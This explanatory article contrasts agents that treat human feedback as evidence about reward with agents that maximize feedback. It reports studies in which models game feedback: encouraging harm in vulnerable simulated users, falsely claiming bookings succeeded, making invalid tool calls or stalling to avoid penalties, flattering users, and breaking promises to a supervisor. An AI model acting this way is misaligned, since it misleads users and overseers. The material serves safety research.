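# Human Feedback as Evidence About Reward or as the Quantity to Maximize

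## Two ways an agent can use human feedback

Human feedback is anything a person gives an AI system that bears on what it should do, such as a star rating, a choice between two answers, or a push that moves a robot arm off its course. Developers rely on it because nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from software. A system can treat the feedback as evidence about what the person wants and act on its best estimate of that, or it can try to maximize the feedback itself. The two approaches often produce the same behaviour, since useful work usually earns good ratings. The behaviour differs when the system can affect the rating by some means other than doing the work well.

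### Agents, rewards and kinds of feedback

Explaining the distinction requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial, error and reward. An *agent* is whatever takes the actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a chatbot whose actions are its replies. At each step, the agent acts in the current state of the world, and the world moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which gives each action a probability in each state. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions, with higher numbers for better ones.

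Because actions have uncertain results, the agent compares policies by *expected value*, which is the sum of the possible reward totals, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 3. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility.

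All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the right reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a well-known example in which that assumption fails. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. In many real problems, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the *intended reward*, which measures what the person wants and which the agent cannot observe, from the *observed reward*, which is the number the agent receives.

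People can give feedback in several forms. With a *rating*, a person watches the agent and scores what it did, often just with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With a *comparison*, the person only has to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour. A *correction* changes the behaviour directly, as when somebody pushes a robot away from a table edge. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also treat switching a robot off as feedback. The person could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the rest of its planned motion was worse than standing still.

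*Approval* is a person's judgement of how good an action is, including its expected later consequences. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it only by order, so that one action gets higher approval than another if the person would rather the agent took it. A chess teacher who awards points only for captured pieces is giving rewards, and the pupil must work out alone which other moves lead to captures. A teacher who scores each move for its quality is giving approval.

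None of these forms of feedback determines how an agent should use it. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) covers methods that use a trainer's ratings directly as the reward. In one method from 2011, each button press by the trainer counted as +0.5 or −0.5, and no press counted as 0. The agent learned useful policies while the trainer was consistent and worse ones when the trainer was not.

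Another method in the survey, Advise, assumes that each of the trainer's labels is correct with probability C. If the trainer has called an action "right" Δ more times than "wrong", Advise estimates the probability that the action is good as C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). With C = 0.8 and a surplus of three "right" labels, this is about 0.98. With C = 0.5, meaning the trainer labels at random, it stays at 0.5 however many labels come in. The survey classifies both methods as using feedback as reward, but Advise uses labels as evidence about whether an action is good, and it gives less weight to labels from a less reliable trainer.

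### The two objectives

Write F_i for the feedback at step i, h_t for everything the agent has done and observed up to now, m for the last step and π for a policy. A *signal maximizer* picks the policy that makes the expected sum of feedback as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} F_i \;\middle|\; h_t, \pi\right]$$

This is the standard reinforcement learning agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, with feedback as its observed reward. An *evidence agent* has a different quantity inside the sum:

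$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i;\theta) \;\middle|\; h_t, \pi\right]$$

Here θ is what the person wants, S_i is the state at step i, and R(S_i; θ) is the intended reward of that state. The quantity to maximize no longer includes feedback. Feedback still appears in the history h_t, where it gives the agent evidence about θ, and in the future histories to which the policy can respond.

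The agent cannot see θ, so it averages over a probability distribution. It starts with a *prior*, P(θ), its belief before any feedback, and revises that belief by Bayes' rule each time feedback F arrives after an action a:

$$P(\theta \mid F, a) = \frac{P(F \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(F \mid \theta', a)\,P(\theta')}$$

The agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about what the person wants by the probability of the observed feedback under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The factor P(F | θ, a), called the *human model* or likelihood, is the probability of this feedback if the person wants θ and the agent has done a. Including a matters because an agent whose human model takes its own action into account can discount praise that it would have received anyway.

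An agent that treats feedback as evidence about reward needs a model of how people give feedback. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a noisy choice in which the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward, so people usually pick good options but sometimes make mistakes. Other models are possible, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to supply one. The agent can't fit the model itself because the intended reward never appears in the data, and a wrong model can push the agent back towards seeking favorable feedback for its own sake.

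Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an early and influential formulation of the evidence design as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. A robot that watches someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to help them get coffee, not to want coffee itself. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that the assistant in such a game has no incentive to deceive the person, because its performance depends on the true reward and not on the feedback.

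Everitt and colleagues warn that, under the second objective, an agent evaluating a plan must account for what it would learn while carrying it out. Scoring every future plan by a best guess of θ from the feedback so far is a subtle mistake, as the following example shows.

### A plan and two ways to describe it

An assistant has drawn up a plan, which is useful to its user with probability 0.6. The assistant can describe the plan plainly or embellish the description. With a plain description, the user gives a thumbs-up with probability 0.9 if the plan is useful and 0.2 if it is not. With an embellished one, the probability is 0.95 either way. After the rating, the assistant either carries the plan out, for an intended reward of +1 if the plan is useful and −1 if it is not, or drops it, for 0. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. The assistant knows these probabilities but does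 not know whether the plan is useful.

The signal maximizer needs only the chance of a thumbs-up.

- Plain: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62
- Embellished: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.95

This agent embellishes, and it would do so even if the plan were certain to be useful, because a plain description of such a plan earns a thumbs-up only 0.9 of the time. After the rating, no more feedback is coming, so carrying out the plan and dropping it are equally good by the agent's objective. If it carries out every plan, the user gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.

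The evidence agent has to work out what each rating would tell it and what it would do next. After an embellished description and a thumbs-up, Bayes' rule gives

P(useful | thumbs-up) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6.

A thumbs-down gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02), which is 0.6 again, so the rating doesn't change the belief. At that belief, carrying out the plan has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is better than the 0 from dropping the plan, so the expected reward of embellishing is 0.2.

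A plain description leads to one of four outcomes:

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Plan useful | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Plan not useful | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 |

After a thumbs-up, the probability that the plan is useful rises to 0.54 / 0.62, about 0.87. Carrying it out has an expected reward of about 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, so the agent goes ahead. After a thumbs-down, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.38, about 0.16, and the expected reward of carrying it out falls to about −0.68, so the agent drops the plan and gets 0. When these rewards are weighted by how often each rating occurs, the plain description has an expected reward of 0.62 × 0.74 + 0.38 × 0, or about 0.46.

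So the evidence agent describes the plan plainly, which has an expected value of 0.46, compared with 0.2 for the other description. Stopping bad plans after a thumbs-down adds 0.32, and stopping good plans by mistake loses 0.06, for a net gain of 0.26. An agent that took the shortcut of scoring future outcomes by its present belief would miss this gain, because it would value carrying out the plan at 0.2 under either description and have no reason to prefer one.

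In this example, the evidence agent prefers the plain description only when the user's rating could change its decision. It would carry out the plan even after a thumbs-down if the prior probability that the plan is useful were above about 0.89, and drop it even after a thumbs-up if that probability were below about 0.18. In either case the plain and embellished descriptions would tie. The agent never does better by embellishing.

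### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method that developers have used most widely to turn language models into assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a hybrid of the two designs. In its first stage people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any output a score. The usual fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which sets the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j at

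$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

where r_i and r_j are hidden strengths. Equal strengths make the choice a coin toss, a lead of 1 gives the stronger output a 0.73 chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the observed preferences as a noisy reflection of the underlying strengths, and training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is feedback as evidence, human model included. It falls short of Bayes' rule in that it usually ends with a single best fit and no distribution over the possibilities.

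The second stage trains the language model, now the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. The score is the reward in this stage, and the policy's objective doesn't account for the possibility that the score is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training for highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method with neural networks, justified using a reward model by the human time it saved. Reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score in full. With a learned model, fifteen minutes to five hours of a non-expert's feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

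How close the hybrid comes to an evidence agent depends on the raters. If they see everything the agent does and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of behaviour up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this result and then considers raters who see only part of what happened. If the reward model is fitted as if they saw everything, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one whose behaviour looks best to the raters.

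In the example of the assistant and its plan, using feedback as evidence also turns into maximizing it. A reward model fitted to the user's ratings with no allowance for embellishment will score embellished descriptions at 0.95 and plain ones at 0.62. A policy that maximizes those scores will embellish, as the signal maximizer did.

Training directly on users' ratings is the pure case of feedback as the quantity to maximize. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a heart emoji and used the prediction as one of three rewards. RLHF also uses a learned reward model, but that model estimates a quality that supposedly lies behind people's choices, while Meta's estimates the chance of the reaction itself. The difference is small in practice, because a Bradley–Terry score is also just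 the number that best reproduces the raters' choices.

Companies have used user feedback in training to varying degrees. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become flattering (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five user signals for Meta's chat characters and kept two, which they used only to select training examples. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those users.

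Treating feedback as evidence does not by itself remove the agent's incentive to influence it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent that learns its reward function while optimizing for it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to obtain. The agent's actions affect the person's feedback in both designs, so what matters is whether a design gives the agent a reason to shape that feedback.

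## Agents that maximize the feedback signal

The assistant that embellished its plan earned a better rating without having a better plan. The same can happen with any agent for which three premises hold:

1. The agent chooses the actions that bring the most expected feedback.
2. Its actions can affect the person who gives the feedback, or the channel that carries it, by some route other than good work.
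3. Some such influence brings more feedback than doing the task well.

If all three are true, the agent has a reason to exert the influence and will do so once it is capable enough to find out how.

### Testing the premises

A signal maximizer meets the first premise by definition, although a neural network trained on feedback may not. The second premise is rarely in doubt, because people usually see only part of what an agent did, and flattery or a false report can sway their ratings. Paid raters have some protection that users lack because, as Williams and Carroll point out, the model usually has no information about the particular rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

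An agent can also exploit the feedback channel without misleading anyone. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a flaw in the training pipeline, which at first discarded any example containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never counted against it. The engineers fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

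The third premise can be false. In the plan example, if the user always approved of useful plans, an assistant that knew its plan was useful would gain nothing by embellishing it. An agent gains most from influencing feedback when it can't get good feedback honestly, which is when Composer's broken commands appeared. A more capable agent fails at fewer tasks but is also better at finding ways to influence feedback, and the argument doesn't determine which effect is larger.

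Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people with work to finish notice when it goes wrong, so each exploit amounts to a bug report. This argument is plausible for code, where Composer usually gets a response within an hour, but less reassuring for advice whose harm appears months later. Even in coding, the company found one exploit by monitoring the model. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Its rate of editing fell steeply until the engineers changed the reward.

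### Sycophancy, feedback gaming and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the broadest term for these failures. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as behaviour that raises the measured reward while bypassing or damaging the intended objective. The measured reward need not come from a person, so a coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass is reward hacking. Formal work on reward tampering distinguishes corrupting the process that produces a reward from exploiting a badly written reward, but the survey's term covers both.

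*Feedback gaming* is Williams and Carroll's term for winning positive feedback from people by harmful means, such as manipulation or deception. *Sycophancy* refers to a behaviour regardless of its cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define it as inappropriate agreement, in which a reply endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified.

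A sycophantic reply is weak evidence that an agent is gaming feedback, because the prompt alone can make such replies more common. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. An agent can also game feedback without agreeing with anyone, for example by reporting a success that never happened.

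### Training on simulated users

Williams and Carroll tested whether training on user ratings would produce feedback gaming in a model that showed little of it at the start. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the model held conversations, and an algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. The next round used the updated model.

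They built four settings in which honest replies could score badly:

| Setting | What stood in the way of honest replies | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Users wanted support for a harmful desire | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool failed, which users could not see | To claim success, or to talk users out of the trip |
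| Advice on a risky action | Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Users wanted agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one small model.

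Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and Carroll repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Vulnerable users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement, while users whose descriptions suggested independence did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest appropriately. The result held when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

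A 2% share of vulnerable users is enough because the model can tell them apart from other users. If it couldn't, manipulating everyone would increase total feedback only if the gain from each vulnerable user were more than 49 times the loss from each other user. Once it can, the reply that gets the most feedback from a vulnerable user no longer depends on how many other users there are. A smaller share only means that the model has fewer examples to learn from during training.

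Mixing standard safety data into every round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could have given a developer false confidence. The benchmarks were poor at detecting the behaviour even without the added safety data. Training on manipulable users often left sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

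A second approach used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and Carroll tried a general instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that trained against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Although the filter caught most of the harmful examples in the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

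The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Williams and Carroll call the advice setting unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harm in conversations of up to ten steps, and attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training. They argue that the targeting result requires only a small minority of real users to give exploitable ratings, and cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human raters in lower-stakes tasks.

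### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o's sycophancy gives some evidence from real users. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on May 2, it added that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

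The update combined several changes, including the thumbs-up signal, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and described no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The episode is consistent with the argument about signal maximizers, but it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data.

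OpenAI said it missed the problem because its offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would be expected to pass.

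OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would penalize flattery that users later regret, but long-term satisfaction is still feedback, and an agent could influence it too.

### How often agreement pays

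If people rarely reward agreement with a false belief, the third premise fails for sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human comparisons makes a model more sycophantic. In RLHF, developers usually maximize the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The exact solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

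Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is the learned reward, β sets how strongly training optimizes for that reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting the user. The trained model then agrees about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2. If correcting earns one more unit instead, agreement falls to about 8% with β = 1. If the starting model never agreed, the trained model wouldn't either, because training multiplies the starting probability, which is zero.

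Shapira and colleagues proved that, in general, sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated with the exponential factor across the starting model's replies. Under weak optimization, comparing the average reward of agreeing replies with that of corrective ones is enough to tell whether sycophancy will rise.

Even when most raters prefer agreeing replies to corrective ones, the agreeing replies may not have the higher average reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. Suppose they prefer it with probability 0.6 in nine pairs out of ten, and with probability 0.01 in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative. Weak optimization would then reduce agreement, because a few strong preferences for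 correction outweigh many mild ones for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a simple way of applying more optimization. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others.

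Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three large preference datasets to measure how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement arose where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

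These findings weaken the claim that human feedback generally teaches flattery, but a model can still learn it in particular cases because optimization acts on each kind of prompt separately. A reward model that usually favours correction can push a policy towards agreement on the prompts where it favours agreement.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example with a one-unit gap, a penalty of one unit would bring agreement back to 20%. They prove that their penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising, but they do not test it in training. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

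### Language agents in the AI Safety Gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid-based games that researchers built in 2017 to separate the reward an agent observes from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts them into text for language models. In one game, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, without any training on the game, averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden score. The prompts left out the goal, so some failures may reflect confusion. In a boat-racing game, telling one Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, out of a maximum of about 45.

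Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both observed reward and hidden score. Training opened a gap between the two. In a game where a shortcut lowers reward only when a supervisor is present, the largest model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden score. In the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single reward tile, which earned them about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden score.

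Several standard fixes failed, including finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and a bonus for varied outputs. Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to the models' initial competence. In their account, the models found a nearby source of reward at once, and training strengthened that behaviour before they had tried anything better.

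### Training incentives and a policy's goals

The boat race is also evidence against the first premise. Completing laps would have earned about 50 in observed reward, more than twice what the models earned by stepping back and forth. An agent that understood the game and chose its actions by expected reward would have completed laps. The trained models instead repeated what had earned reward during training.

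Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the general form of this objection in 2022, arguing that reward is not the optimization target of most trained agents. In the methods Turner had in mind, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, making the computations that led to the reward more likely to run again. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever made the robot recognize rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but it won't necessarily try to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to do something other than clear rubbish, and a robot whose goal was to clear rubbish would have reason to avoid that.

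Training selects for agents that earn high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as clearing rubbish. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their overriding goal.

How far the objection applies depends on the algorithm. A program that predicts the reward of each available plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is built to maximize the signal. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which discusses Turner's claim, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has conceded that language models differ from the robot because they already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen reasoning that uses it.

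Even where the objection succeeds, training still rewards influencing the feedback. If a model sometimes flatters or misleads people, and those replies get higher ratings than its others, training will make them more common. The model doesn't need to represent the rating or care about it. Shapira and colleagues' formula, for instance, contains a starting distribution and a reward but no goal. Williams and Carroll's models may be another example. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused the reply, but it doesn't look like the reasoning of an agent pursuing thumbs-up ratings.

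The argument's predictions depend on which case holds. If only the training process favours influence, the model learns the forms of influence it happened to try that earned reward. If the policy itself aims to maximize the signal, it can work out new forms, and it will change its behaviour when it learns that the signal rewards something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this second prediction to test versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool,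 and could finish only by breaking the promise.

A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model that had only learned a habit of finishing tasks should have behaved much the same in both conditions. The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what the documents described the grader as rewarding, and a similar increase appeared in neutral choices of coding style.

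The team also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, this model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same comparison on a second model, Kimi K2.5, gave 15 points compared with 2.

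This is direct evidence that some policies come to follow the signal, although the signal here came from an automated grader, not a person. The evidence covers one o3 training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers had to refine the invented documents extensively before the method worked reliably. Their measure also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal.

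Training scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities either. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an AI that pursues reward, one that follows a set of learned habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends, but argues that several similar goals are plausible for the same reasons.

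## Learning processes an agent can steer

In the plan example, the evidence agent could not make itself more confident in the plan by embellishing the description, but some ways of learning from people lack this protection. Armstrong and colleagues asked what conditions a rule for learning a reward function must meet to prevent the agent from pushing the result towards whichever reward function is easiest to maximize. Their agent learns and acts at the same time, so one action can affect both how well it does and what counts as doing well.

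### Histories, environments and learning rules

The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this n times. A *history*, h_m, records the actions and observations of the first m steps, and h_n is the complete history. An *environment*, μ, gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over environments, ξ, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

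A reward function R gives a complete history a single score. A *learning process*, ρ, is a rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h_n, ρ). The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

A policy can raise this sum legitimately, by producing histories that score well under a given reward function. It can also raise the sum by producing histories after which ρ assigns high probability to a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

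A learning process is deliberately defined loosely, as a prior with an update rule. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives an example in which an AI's goal depends on whether a coin shows heads or tails. The AI starts at 50–50 and becomes certain when it looks, which seems like learning. If it can also turn the coin over, it is choosing its own goal, but it still has a prior and an update rule, so the definition still applies. The definition also covers an AI that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it. The useful question is which of these update rules should count as learning.

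### A child choosing a career

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward function R_B rewards a banking career, and R_D rewards a medical one. Banking is easier to succeed in, so R_B is worth 10 to the child and R_D only 1. The child takes a single action, asking either its mother (M) or its father (F), and that parent's answer determines the reward function. So ρ gives R_B probability 1 if the answer is "banker" and R_D probability 1 if it is "doctor".

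The example has four possible environments, named by the mother's answer and then the father's: BB, BD, DB and DD. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but changing the child's prior is enough to change whether the child can steer the outcome.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree (BB or DD, ½ each) | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
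| All four pairs are equally likely | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

### Learning a fact about the environment

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be some η, a probability of each reward function given the environment, such that for every R and every complete history

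$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

On the right-hand side, the history affects only the probability the agent assigns to each environment. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which one it is in.

When the parents always agree, η assigns R_B to the environment BB and R_D to DD. Hearing "banker" from either parent shows the child that it is in BB, so R_B becomes certain, which matches ρ. The child chooses which parent to ask, but that choice doesn't affect the answer.

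An evidence agent that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed θ also has an uninfluenceable learning process according to its own model, since θ can be part of the environment. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, which gave an early version of the definition, imagined an optimist about value learning replying that the starting state should of course determine what the agent learns. The optimist has a point, but the definition is relative to the agent's own prior and its own account of how feedback arises, and both can be wrong.

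### Expected reward that no policy can move

A weaker condition looks only at averages. Reward functions can be averaged because each is just a score for every history, so "half R_B and half R_D" is itself a reward function. Write e_ρ(h_n) for the average of the reward functions that ρ leaves in play after a complete history, weighted by their probabilities. A process is *unriggable* if, from any history h_m that the agent might have reached, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy π:

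$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

If the sum depends on π, the process is *riggable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Substituting the formula with η into the sum leaves an expression that depends on the agent's future only through its expected future belief about which environment it is in. Under Bayes' rule, that expected belief equals its present belief. The sum becomes the average reward function that η assigns to each environment, weighted by how likely the environment is now, so it does not depend on π.

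Once the policy no longer matters, the expected reward function has a definite value at every step. Whatever action the agent takes next, the average of the possible new values equals the current one. The expected reward function is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The assistant's belief about its plan was also a martingale. Whichever description it chose, its possible later beliefs averaged to its starting value of 0.6, so it could decide how much to learn but could not expect to become more confident in the plan.

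Suppose the child thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The mother says "banker" in BB and BD, which have a combined probability of ½, and the father says it in BB and DB, also ½. The expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. More generally, the process is unriggable exactly when the child thinks BD and DB are equally likely.

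It is still influenceable, as a short proof by contradiction shows. Suppose a suitable η did exist.

1. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and ρ makes R_B certain. The probabilities that η gives R_B in BB and in BD must therefore average 1, so both are 1. In BD, the reward function is certainly R_B.
2. If the father says "doctor", the child is equally likely to be in BD or DD, and ρ makes R_D certain. By the same reasoning, the reward function in BD is certainly R_D.

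When the parents disagree about which career is right, no fact about the world settles the question. The child settles it by picking a parent, without knowing in advance which one it will pick.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, and an unriggable one is like a treatment whose effects average out to zero across patients. This fits the example, where switching from the mother to the father changes the answer from banker to doctor in BD and from doctor to banker in DB.

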